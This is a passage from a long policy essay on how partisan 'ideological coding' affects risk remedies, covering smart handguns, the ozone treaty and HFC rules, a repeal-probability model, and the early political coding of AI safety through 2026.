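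A gun owner could oppose the sale to prevent the ban without misunderstanding the device or coding it ideologically. But most American gun owners lived outside New Jersey, so its law did not limit what they could buy. Some may have feared that their own states would copy it. Others were probably defending fellow gun owners or reacting to a product they associated with gun control. Ideological coding is a more plausible explanation for their opposition.

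Politicians in both parties then tried to remove the mandate, but they disagreed about what should replace it. Loretta Weinberg, a Democratic sponsor of the 2002 law, offered to repeal it if the NRA stopped obstructing smart guns. Four Republicans proposed a repeal in New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A113* (2014), which died in committee. Democrats later passed a bill to replace the mandate with a law requiring gun shops to stock smart guns, but Chris Christie, the Republican governor, vetoed it in January 2016. The mandate stayed in force for another three years.

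### What gun owners doubted about the device

Many gun owners had practical reasons to avoid smart guns, regardless of what New Jersey did. Someone who buys a handgun for self-defence needs it to fire at once, perhaps in the dark and with wet hands. In *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I*, a gun-rights writer warned in 2000 that buyers would strongly resist a gun that worked only 99% of the time. Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US* reports that when Biofire demonstrated its pistol in 2023, one prototype twice failed to fire, though a replacement worked. Batteries are another weakness, and the LNK9's manufacturer recommends charging it every day.

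Members of the Maryland board also worried that people could hack the electronics to bypass the lock or make the gun fully automatic. There is some evidence for the first concern, since a hacker known as Plore unlocked an iP1 in 2017 with about $15 worth of magnets. Some members feared that owners would trust the lock too much and leave a loaded gun in the open, which is how Biofire suggests keeping its pistol. Price matters too, since an ordinary pistol of the same calibre often costs around $500.

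Surveys of demand have produced very different results. In a 2013 survey funded by the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade group, 14% of Americans said they were likely to buy a smart gun. When Julia Wolfson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins surveyed 3,949 people in January 2015, 59% said they would consider a "childproof" gun if they were buying a new weapon (Medical Xpress, 2016). The wording probably explains much of the difference, because people can consider a childproof gun without committing to pay for one.

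In a 2016 survey of 1,444 gun owners, about 80% supported the sale of smart guns, but only 19% were likely to pay an extra $300 for one, and 70% were concerned about reliability, according to The Trace. If most owners had objected mainly on political grounds, seeing smart guns as a threat to their rights, far fewer would have supported selling them. However, only 48% had heard of smart guns before, according to KUNC (2019), so many probably did not know about the New Jersey law.

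Politics may also have influenced the owners' doubts about reliability without their noticing, just as a party cue influenced Cohen's students more than they realised. An experiment like the one with light bulbs, in which either a gun-rights group or a gun-control group recommended the gun, would show more clearly whether it did.

Political opposition probably did more than price or reliability to keep smart guns out of shops, though both of those limited how many people would have bought one. Political pressure also made doubts about reliability harder to settle, because smart guns could not build up a record of working when their owners needed them if nobody could buy them.

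### Opposition from gun-control campaigners

Some people who wanted fewer gun deaths also opposed smart guns. Josh Sugarmann, founder of the Violence Policy Center, argued that the devices would prevent few homicides and suicides, and that a gun marketed as safe could tempt people who would otherwise not own a gun. The center also objected to spending public money on research that would help gun makers find new customers.

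The surveys give this argument some support. In the 2015 survey, people without guns were especially interested in a childproof one, though the question asked them to imagine they were already buying a gun. Among the owners surveyed in 2016, those who already stored their guns safely were 50% more likely to want a smart gun, so the device might sell best to the owners who needed it least. Campbell and Kay found solution aversion among supporters of gun control too, so it may have made some campaigners readier to accept the argument. But the argument depends on how many buyers would be new to guns and how many would be replacing an ordinary gun, which only sales could show.

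### Sales after New Jersey dropped the mandate

New Jersey repealed the mandate in July 2019. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), which had 15 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans, created a commission to set standards and keep a list of approved smart guns. Within 60 days of the first listing, every gun shop in the state must offer at least one approved model, but shops can still sell ordinary handguns. A shop that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to $500 for a first offence and $1,000 for a second, and loses its licence for six months after a third.

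Gun-rights groups still objected. A spokesman for the National Shooting Sports Foundation called the new rule unworkable, according to *N.J. Governor Signs Law to Require Firearm Retailers to Sell "Smart Guns"* in America's 1st Freedom. The commission has also moved slowly. It began meeting only in 2022 (NRA-ILA, 2023) and approved its standards in June 2023. The New Jersey Attorney General's Office, on its web page *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, describes the process for listing a gun as still in preparation.

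The main change for manufacturers is that a sale in another state no longer has any legal effect in New Jersey. A gun goes on the list only after someone applies and the gun passes a test. Biofire planned to avoid triggering the rule, according to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric ‘Smart Gun’ reaches pre-orders*, although the law lets others apply too. The company began taking orders in April 2023 and announced its first deliveries in August 2024. It has testified against smart-gun mandates in several states, arguing that they slow adoption, and it also has a commercial reason to oppose them because many of its potential customers are against mandates.

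The Maryland Handgun Roster Board sees some merit in Biofire's argument, because the Board had little progress to report until around the time New Jersey dropped its mandate. That timing is only modest evidence for the argument. No smart gun was on sale before the 2002 law either, and Biofire's founder, Kai Kloepfer, started work on the idea about seven years before the repeal. Smartphones also made fingerprint and face sensors much better and cheaper in those years. The mandate clearly gave people a reason to block the iP1, but its repeal has not brought back the large manufacturers that once worked on smart guns. None of the three companies now selling them publishes sales figures, and the Board describes the market as very limited.

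The Board voted unanimously to approve the LNK9 on 3 June 2026, according to the minutes in Maryland State Police's *Presiding Officer's Written Statement for Closing a Meeting*. The members present included an NRA representative and a representative of a group that campaigns against handgun violence, and the two had voted on opposite sides over several ordinary pistols that day. The vote decided only whether Maryland dealers could sell the LNK9, and approval would not restrict the sale of any other gun.

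## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a remedy adopted across parties

The chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In 1986 it accepted regulation that it had resisted for years, and most of the American industry did the same, whereas other gun makers shunned Smith & Wesson after it accepted new safety rules in 2000. In 1987 Ronald Reagan's administration agreed to a treaty to cut CFC production, and no senator voted against it.

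### From a hypothesis to an aerosol ban

Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, clean electronics and make foam. CFCs are not flammable or poisonous, and they are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere intact. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine there. A chlorine atom helps turn ozone into ordinary oxygen but is not used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer.

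Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone from CFCs, and a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays anyway. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that demand soon fell by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants, with exemptions for "essential uses". American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

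Public interest then faded. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in adding rules. Two events revived the issue. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA and won a settlement that committed the agency to decide on further limits, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. Then in May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, a loss that newspapers called a hole.

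### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

Declassified records from the National Security Archive (2024) show that the administration came close to opposing a strong treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz and the EPA wanted deep cuts. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from the White House budget office and the US Trade Representative.

Some opponents worried about who was on the other side. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a young White House aide who later ran The Wall Street Journal's editorial page, warned colleagues that the administration might find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party!" Gigot also questioned the science and the cost to American industry, but his remark about the Greens is the kind of party cue that Cohen tested. Hodel's side lost ground when reporters heard that he had supposedly suggested hats and sunscreen as an alternative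 to a treaty. According to Time, the press ridiculed him.

In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer, with benefits around 100 times the costs. It estimated that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, and thought this was also worth the cost.

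Reagan met his advisers on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The White House chose not to publicise the decision.

Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The Senate approved it the following March by 83 votes to 0, according to the roll-call database Voteview.

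### How the treaty works

The original treaty did not ban CFCs. Its members tightened the limits twice within five years.

| Meeting | CFC limits for richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | No production after 1999 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | No production after 1995 |

Each limit applies to a group of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone they destroy. CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, has a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80. Because the limit covers the group as a whole, a country can start with the uses that are cheapest to replace. Members can also vote to bring forward the dates for chemicals already on the list, and the result binds them all. The United States could accept the earlier date for the main CFCs without another vote in the Senate, where parties take public positions.

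Members of the Montreal Protocol can exempt a use that is necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, if no acceptable alternative exists. Asthma inhalers were the best-known example. Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out, because members could not buy CFCs from non-members. Without these rules, production could have moved to countries that had not joined.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. They argued that rich countries, which used more than 80% of CFCs, had caused the problem, and in 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the switch away from these chemicals. Every country has since joined the treaty.

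The treaty also created expert panels to review the science and the alternatives. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, describes the technology panel in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Two American studies in 1979 had relied heavily on what industry said was possible, and concluded that the country could cut CFC use by at most 25% or 50% at any price. The new panel split the problem into uses such as refrigeration, solvents and foams, and recruited engineers mainly from the companies that bought CFCs. Those companies now faced a 50% cut, so they had a reason to share what they knew. The panel mixed people with competing commercial interests so each could challenge the others' exaggerated claims. It repeatedly found that faster cuts were possible, and was usually right or slightly too cautious.

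### Attempts to undo the ban

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and some of them opposed the CFC ban the next year. John Doolittle of California introduced a bill to postpone the ban from 1996 to 2000, according to Down To Earth. Tom DeLay of Texas, the third-ranking Republican in the House, also sponsored legislation against the ban.

AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995) describes a September 1995 hearing at which skeptics challenged the science behind the phaseout. The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, had called the theory of global warming "at worst...liberal clap trap", and a witness, Fred Singer, denied that scientists agreed about ozone depletion. But another Republican, Sherwood Boehlert, defended relying on the best science available, as did Kevin Fay, who represented 250 companies that made or used the chemicals. Fay said that industry had expected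 research to disprove the theory of ozone depletion, but had changed its mind after taking part in an international assessment.

Arizona passed a law in favour of Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs. The Republican governor, Fife Symington, blamed fears about the ozone layer on "hokey science", according to Phoenix New Times' *Freon Easy*. Federal law still applied there, and the national ban took effect on schedule.

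These politicians used the same arguments against ozone science that others used against climate science, and Rohrabacher's subcommittee moved on to global warming that November. They had started too late on CFCs, because the ban was three months away at the time of the hearing and companies that had already paid for new equipment would have gained little from a reprieve for their slower competitors.

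### Why opposition did not last

The best-supported explanation is that the largest producers came to expect to profit from regulation. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain that DuPont earned little from its main CFCs by the 1980s, partly because the aerosol ban had left the industry with too many factories. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skills to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. It also expected new American limits and preferred a treaty that would bind its European competitors too.

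Commercial interest also helps explain why Britain, whose scientists had discovered the ozone hole, opposed strict controls. Its largest chemical company, ICI, exported CFCs, and European firms still sold them for aerosol sprays.

However, that interest was partly a result of earlier regulation. DuPont had found possible substitutes in the 1970s but stopped developing them because there was no market. Even in 1986 it wanted a freeze rather than a 50% cut. Parson rejects the idea that ozone was an unusually easy problem, since the treaty followed ten years of deadlock. It looks easy now because the limits led companies to find alternatives, including some that DuPont had not planned for. Electronics firms, for example, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or found ways to avoid cleaning them.

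Low cost to consumers probably mattered too. Giving up a spray can was a small sacrifice, and CFCs made up little of the price of most products that contained them. If a $500 refrigerator held $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold rise in the price of CFCs would add $18. Owners of older cars with CFC air conditioning faced a larger bill, which may be one reason for the revolt in hot Arizona. But low cost does not guarantee agreement between parties. The parties divided over Covid-19 vaccines even though they were free.

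Sunstein argues that the United States supported the treaty because it stood to gain far more than it would spend, even if it acted alone. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, replies that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive and credits a coalition of scientists, officials and diplomats who prevailed despite Reagan's long resistance, helped by luck and the quick arrival of substitutes. The White House records support Sunstein on the final decision, because the economists' estimates weakened Hodel's case just before Reagan had to choose. They support Grundmann on the preceding months, when Shultz and the EPA kept a strong treaty under discussion despite opposition from much of the cabinet.

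The ozone hole gave people a simple picture of the danger, and skin cancer was a harm they could easily imagine. The hole cannot explain the first round of action, because Americans had given up aerosols a decade before anyone saw it. It better explains the second round, since it ended the political stalemate almost at once, even though scientists were still arguing in 1986 about what caused it.

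The evidence that trusted messengers made the difference is weaker. Senators had voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty before Reagan made his decision, and the White House then kept that decision quiet. A conservative president's support may therefore have done little at the time to reassure Republicans in the way unexpected endorsements did in Cohen's experiment. Reagan's public praise for the treaty in 1988 may have made later attacks on it harder. Fay's testimony in 1995 probably persuaded Republicans more than testimony from an environmentalist would have, though no one tested this.

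Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and commercial incentives were all necessary. That is plausible, but a single case where all three were present can't show what would have happened without one of them. The parties were also less divided on most subjects in the 1980s, so the treaty might have passed easily for reasons that had little to do with ozone.

### The Kigali Amendment

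A later vote on the same treaty partly separates these causes. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too, which could prevent up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. The new danger was climate change, which lacked a vivid image like the ozone hole and already divided the parties. Industry's interest was much the same, because American companies had developed the next generation of refrigerants.

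In December 2020 Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036. Congress had attached it to a spending bill, so that vote is weak evidence of support for the policy. The Senate's separate vote on the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 is better evidence. Senators approved the amendment by 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, weeks after every Republican senator had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act and its climate spending. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* attributes much of the difference between the two 2022 votes to support from business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce.

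The two parties gave different reasons for their votes. In *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage* (2022), Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, spoke of jobs, exports and competition with China and did not dwell on the climate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, praised the amendment for protecting the planet and helping business. Some Republicans objected that China had easier terms as a developing country.

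About 44% of the Republicans who voted supported the amendment, compared with all who voted in 1988. Industry support was therefore enough to win many Republican votes for a climate measure in a polarised Senate, but not enough to restore the earlier consensus.

### The rollback of HFC rules

The EPA loosened some of its rules on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in May 2026. The rules limit a refrigerant's global warming potential, the warming a kilogram causes compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The limit for new supermarket systems was due to be 150 or 300, depending on the equipment, but EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) sets it at 1,400 until 2032. Cold stores may use refrigerants with a potential of up to 700 until then, and installers may use up old stocks of home air conditioners.

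The administration presented this as a partisan correction. The EPA contrasted "the Trump EPA" with the "Biden-era rule", and Trump said at a White House ceremony that the change would lower grocery costs. The agency expects total savings of $976 million by 2050, which is about $7 per American household over 25 years, even if shops pass on all of it.

Grocery chains had asked for the delay, but many equipment makers opposed it because they had already redesigned their products. The AIM Act still reduces the supply of HFCs each year, so letting shops install more equipment that needs them could push up the price. Three trade associations of distributors and contractors, including PHCC, sued on these grounds (PHCC, 2026). In July, 18 Democratic-led states also sued (SEJ, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026). A Georgia refrigeration company is suing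 because it thinks the EPA did not loosen the rules enough (McKenna, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 2026).

State governments have thus split over the HFC rules by party, and companies by what they sell or have already paid for. So far, the dispute has affected the timetable more than the remedy. The AIM Act remains in force, and in June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the EPA carries it out, according to Kurt (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*.

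## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

Of the seven cases, only ozone had a main remedy that both parties backed and that stayed in force. The last column of the table gives the strongest alternative explanation for each outcome, other than ideological coding or, for ozone, the lack of it.

| Case | Group that people linked to the field | Proposals that lost | Proposals that survived | What replaced the losers | Strongest rival explanation |
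|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV and hepatitis B vaccines | Social liberals (HPV only) | HPV school requirements in nearly every state | Hepatitis B requirements | Voluntary HPV vaccination | A new vaccine, given near puberty, with a maker that paid politicians |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Democrats | Federal funding for 22 mRNA projects | Approved mRNA vaccines, core school requirements for older vaccines | Planned work on whole-virus vaccines | Anger at closures and mandates |
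| Climate change | Democrats | National carbon trading, credits for electric cars, wind and solar farms | Credits for nuclear power, carbon capture and biofuels | For carbon trading, tax credits | Cost and lobbying |
| Nuclear power | Environmental left (fear of accidents) | Germany's reactors | Filtered vents in Europe, France's reactors | Coal and imports at first, then more wind and solar | The Fukushima accident |
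| GM crops | Greens and small farmers (opposition) | GM food in European shops, sterile seed | GM animal feed, American GM crops | Conventional ingredients and seed | Little benefit to shoppers |
| Personalised handguns | Supporters of gun control | Smith & Wesson's agreement, the Armatix iP1 | Three small makers' smart guns | Ordinary handguns | Price, reliability and New Jersey's mandate |
| Ozone | Neither party for long | Early limits on HFCs in some new equipment | The CFC ban, the overall cut in HFCs | Looser limits until 2032 | Producers expected to profit |

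No rival explanation fits every case. Cost, for example, explains cuts to energy credits better than it explains refusals of a free vaccine. This supports ideological coding only slightly, because the proposals can easily have failed for different reasons. A harder test is to state what effect coding should have in general and look for cases that don't fit.

### Remedies that resemble a party's programme

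Ideological coding should most hurt proposals that resemble the associated group's other goals. The 2025 budget law broadly fits this prediction, since Republicans ended the tax credits for electric cars but kept those for nuclear power and carbon capture. State climate bills that used environmental justice language also attracted fewer Republicans than bills that didn't.

Emissions trading is a serious counterexample, because it is a market method that Republicans introduced and later rejected. mRNA technology isn't left-wing either, and Republican states banned solar geoengineering although it suits people who trust industry and invention. In these cases, the remedy's sponsors, or the experts and officials behind it, seem to have mattered more than its content, much as in Cohen's experiments with party cues. Grid batteries are a counterexample of the opposite kind, because they kept their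 tax credit despite being part of the Democrats' climate programme.

A resemblance is also easy to see once the votes are known. A fair test would require ranking the remedies by how partisan they look before legislators vote on them.

### Visibility and compulsion

Across the seven cases, mandates did not consistently fare worse than voluntary measures. The HPV bills and New Jersey's handgun law fared badly, but the hepatitis B school requirements were also mandates and fared better, as did the Montreal Protocol, which compelled a whole industry to change. Voluntary measures also met resistance. The electric car credits forced nobody to do anything, and Republicans were already less willing than Democrats to take a Covid-19 vaccine before any government required one.

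These outcomes correlate more closely with how visible a proposal was to the public than with whether it was compulsory. Most people never heard about the hepatitis B requirements, the later CFC deadlines or the American approvals of GM crops, and all of them survived. The 1978 ban on most CFC aerosols is an exception, because it was both conspicuous and compulsory but still lasted. A proposal can also lose its obscurity suddenly, as the ALARA principle in radiation safety did when a president ordered regulators to reconsider it.

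A private benefit protects a proposal against ideological coding less than the light bulb experiment suggests, since many Republicans refused a free vaccine that could have saved their lives. This may be because households can check their electricity bills, but people can't observe the illness a vaccine prevented. Coding can therefore affect whether people believe in the benefit.

### Rejection by a field's own side

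Environmentalists opposed reactors, geoengineering experiments and sterile seed, and some gun-control campaigners opposed smart guns. Each proposal would have allowed something its opponents disliked to continue, whether heavy industry, GM farming or gun ownership. By making that activity safer, it would also have weakened one of their arguments for ending it.

That gives campaigners a motive to reject the remedy, but some of their objections, such as those to sterile seed, were reasonable anyway. This pattern is therefore the hardest of the five to separate from disagreement on the merits.

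In several cases, a field's own side accepted a remedy associated with its opponents. Democrats voted for the Kigali Amendment even though business groups wanted it, many Democrats came to accept nuclear power, and most took a vaccine developed under Trump. A side seems readier to do this when the danger feels urgent.

### Safeguards where the worried group has power

Sweden fitted a filter at Barsebäck before Chernobyl, and the European Union made companies trace GM ingredients throughout the supply chain. In both places, people who feared the technology could win votes or block approvals. American nuclear regulators, who faced less of this pressure, rejected filters their own staff had recommended.

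Countries can adopt filters without pressure from opponents, as France, Switzerland and Finland did. Giving power to the people worried about a risk doesn't always make the public safer. In Germany, their influence also helped to close the reactors, which probably increased deaths from air pollution.

### Changing sides

Emissions trading, Tesla, nuclear power and the Covid-19 vaccines all lost or gained supporters along party lines. Emissions trading lost Republican support over almost two decades, while Tesla lost many of its Democratic buyers in about three years. Of the four, only nuclear power gained new supporters without losing its old ones.

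Other codings have hardly changed, including those of HPV vaccine requirements, smart guns and, in Europe, GM food. Deliberate attempts at recoding have mostly failed. Governor Perry's order did not change the coding of the HPV vaccine in Texas, and Trump's endorsement persuaded few of his strongest supporters to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Climate scientists' appeals on behalf of nuclear power may have worked better, but a warming climate and a gas shortage also strengthened the case for it.

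### Consumers, legislators, regulators and companies

Consumers decide individually and mostly in private, so coding reduces uptake but doesn't end it. For example, most American teenagers have had a dose of the HPV vaccine, although few states require it. Coding affects purchases most when a close substitute exists. A Democrat who disliked Elon Musk could buy another electric car and give up little, whereas someone who refused a Covid-19 vaccine had no comparable alternative.

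Legislators vote in public and by name, and a primary opponent can use the vote against them, so recorded votes show the sharpest party divisions in these cases. Fear of such a vote can also protect an ideologically coded remedy if a committee can keep a bill against it from reaching a floor vote, as committees did with many of the proposed bans on mRNA products.

Regulators usually have to apply a written test, such as whether a benefit justifies its cost, which limits how far they can follow a party. The nuclear commissioners who disagreed about filters did not split along party lines. But an agency's independence depends on the president, and recent orders on radiation and childhood vaccines show how quickly technical decisions can become partisan.

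Companies can make a remedy unavailable to everyone, including people who would have bought it. European supermarkets did this with GM food, and anger from one group of customers was enough to make large gun makers wary of smart guns. But companies also defend investments they have already made. In 1995, firms that had switched away from CFCs had little reason to want the ban postponed, and in 2026 many equipment makers opposed looser rules on HFCs.

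### Speed and durability

Supporters of a remedy may be able to pass it quickly with one party's votes or more slowly with votes from both. As a hypothetical example, suppose that neither kind of measure is in force at the start. In each two-year term, a one-party measure has a 0.3 chance of becoming law if it is not in force and a 0.3 chance of repeal if it is. For a cross-party measure, the chances are 0.2 and 0.05.

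Call the chance of enactment *e*, the chance of repeal *r*, and the chance that the measure is in force after *n* terms *p*ₙ. A measure can be in force next term because it was already law and survived, or because it was not law and passed:

*p*ₙ₊₁ = *p*ₙ(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*ₙ)*e*

Starting from zero, this gives:

*p*ₙ = *e*/(*e* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as the terms pass, so the long-run chance is *e*/(*e* + *r*).

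| Time since the start | One-party measure | Cross-party measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 term (2 years) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 terms | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 3 terms | 0.468 | 0.463 |
| 4 terms | 0.487 | 0.547 |
| Long run | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The one-party measure is more likely to be in force for the first six years, and the cross-party measure is more likely after that. But if we add up the chances for each term, both routes give about 2.17 terms of protection over the first ten years, and the cross-party route gives more only after that. The better route therefore depends on how soon people need the protection. The one-party route is better for a danger that could do permanent harm within four years, and the cross-party route is better for one that will last for decades.

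The calculation assumes that both measures work equally well. But a party may have to weaken a measure to win the other side's votes, as with the voluntary renewable energy goals that both parties sponsored in the states. With these numbers, the cross-party measure is better in the long run only if it does at least five-eighths as much good as the other.

### Whether Congress repeals one-party laws more often

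The result is also sensitive to the repeal rate. If a one-party law had a 0.1 chance of repeal per term instead of 0.3, the one-party route would stay ahead for 18 years.

Congress rarely repeals major laws outright. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Their summary of this research, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, explains that repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has recently returned from a long time in the minority. When Republicans took over Congress in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity roughly tripled the estimated chance of a repeal. Unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws were among the most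 vulnerable, which is relevant to energy tax credits.

These findings show when a majority repeals laws, but not whether it prefers to repeal laws that passed with one party's votes. More direct evidence is mixed. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amended significant laws. Laws from diverse coalitions, such as those passed under divided government, were amended sooner than laws from strong, unified coalitions, which could write a coherent policy and protect it.

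Nyhan reports in *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?* that the same study found laws passed by narrow majorities were more likely to be amended. But a wide majority can come from one very large party as well as from two parties that agree. When Shipan reanalysed the data at Nyhan's request, the number of minority-party votes against a law had no statistically significant effect. That analysis was preliminary. The study is also only an indirect test of whether opponents undo one-party laws, because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it.

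<br>

*Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee, 2026) makes the best case for cross-party laws. It lists seven major one-party victories between 2009 and 2025 and says at least half led to sustained agitation for repeal. Its clearest example is the 2022 climate law, whose credits Congress cut three years later. It also finds that such victories are rare, with only 14% of the 152 priorities that majority parties enacted between 1985 and 2024 passing without significant support from the minority. The fast route in the calculation is therefore usually available only when one party controls the presidency and both chambers.

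However, campaigns for repeal often fail. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures. The one that succeeded was against Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, which had begun without a party divide. Unions and Democrats never managed to remove a clause letting states limit union power from a 1947 labour law that most House Democrats had voted for. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which expanded health insurance, passed with Democratic votes alone and survived a seven-year Republican campaign. Three extreme cases can't show how often repeal succeeds, but they count against the idea that cross-party origins make a law safe.

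A law can also survive only in part. Scheffler (2024) describes several important provisions of the Affordable Care Act that Congress or the courts later removed or cut back, some before they took effect. In 2017 Congress reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero but left the rest of the law in place. A count of formal repeals would miss these changes and much of what happened to the 2022 climate law.

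Before the 2025 cuts, Ragusa thought the climate law had a good chance of surviving because companies in Republican districts were receiving its subsidies (*Undoing Past Policies*). This forecast was too optimistic about wind, solar and electric cars, although Ragusa had warned that Congress can undo a law without formally repealing it. Ragusa also found that repeal is most likely within ten years of a law's passage and much less likely afterwards. The calculation above assumes a constant chance of repeal, so a one-party law that survived its first decade would probably be safer than the table implies.

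Evidence from the courts gives some support for building broad coalitions. Benjamin and Desmarais found in *Standing the Test of Time* that later courts were more likely to treat a Supreme Court precedent negatively if the majority behind it had been ideologically narrow, even after accounting for the majority's size. Courts differ from legislatures, but a decision that satisfies people with different outlooks may leave fewer of them wanting to overturn it.

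A one-party law is at greatest risk of repeal in its early years, especially if it works through the tax code and a united opposition wins power. Researchers have not shown that one-party laws in general are repealed several times as often as other laws, so the gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is probably much too wide.

### Risks that never become coded

Six of the seven cases are well-known political disputes, which are a poor guide to how often ideological coding happens because most risks never divide the public. *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* adds that many risks Americans now agree about have divided people in other countries or periods, so nothing about the risks themselves prevents division.

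Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 risk fields become coded and that 6 of those lose an important remedy as a result. Someone who studied only the 10 would report a 60% chance of harm. For a new field chosen at random, the chance is 0.6%. The 60% figure is relevant once a field has a lasting partisan gap.

Zika shows that working backwards from famous disputes can mislead. By spring 2016, campaigners were blaming the virus on illegal immigration or global warming, in much the same language that the experiment later used. Yet months of national polling found no meaningful difference in opinion by ideology or religion. Similar slogans preceded the HPV dispute, and a historian who looked only at that case might conclude that they reliably cause disputes. Such slogans can divide people in an experiment, where everyone reads them, but outside it most people may never see them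 or may soon forget them.

Comparisons within a case partly correct for this, because they include remedies that escaped the dispute, such as the hepatitis B vaccine.

The seven cases are not independent. The Republican Party turned against both carbon trading and Covid-19 vaccines while the parties were moving apart on nearly everything, and the same administration cut mRNA funding, ended energy credits and loosened the rules on HFCs. Some of what looks like a repeated effect of ideological coding may be one political change counted several times. A stronger study would list risks before anyone knew which would become partisan, then follow all their remedies for twenty years, including those nobody argued about.

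## How AI safety has been coded, up to December 2026

In December 2026, AI safety was not clearly associated with either American party, so researchers can still follow its political coding from an early stage. People in the field try to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, through misuse or because the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. They propose, for example, that companies test new models for dangerous abilities and monitor what those models do. Different people have associated the field with a philanthropic movement, the Biden administration, "woke" technology, national security, populists of left and right, and one company, Anthropic. Some of these associations would put off conservatives, and others the left.

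### Effective altruism and the quarrel with AI ethics

AI safety's oldest association is with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The movement overlaps with the Bay Area rationalists, a community that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI. The association is well founded, and both members and critics make it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and say effective altruism heavily influenced its course. Charities close to the movement funded much of the early research. In the movement's own surveys, about three-quarters of members place themselves on the left or centre-left. These surveys indicate who joined the field early, but few Americans know what effective altruism is.

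Some of the field's first opponents were also on the left. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software. Many argue that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Engineers sometimes reply that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separately the two groups work. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the 6,442 used terms from both fields. They then mapped co-authorship, which they considered a better sign of engagement than citation. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, far more than chance would produce. Just 5% of papers supplied over 85% of the links between the fields.

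The separation is real, but the study may exaggerate it. About half of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields across their papers, which doesn't fit well with two isolated camps. Researchers also tend to write with people in their own specialty, so without a comparison with two uncontroversial specialties, we can't tell how much of the 83.1% is due to the quarrel.

### From "safety" to "security"

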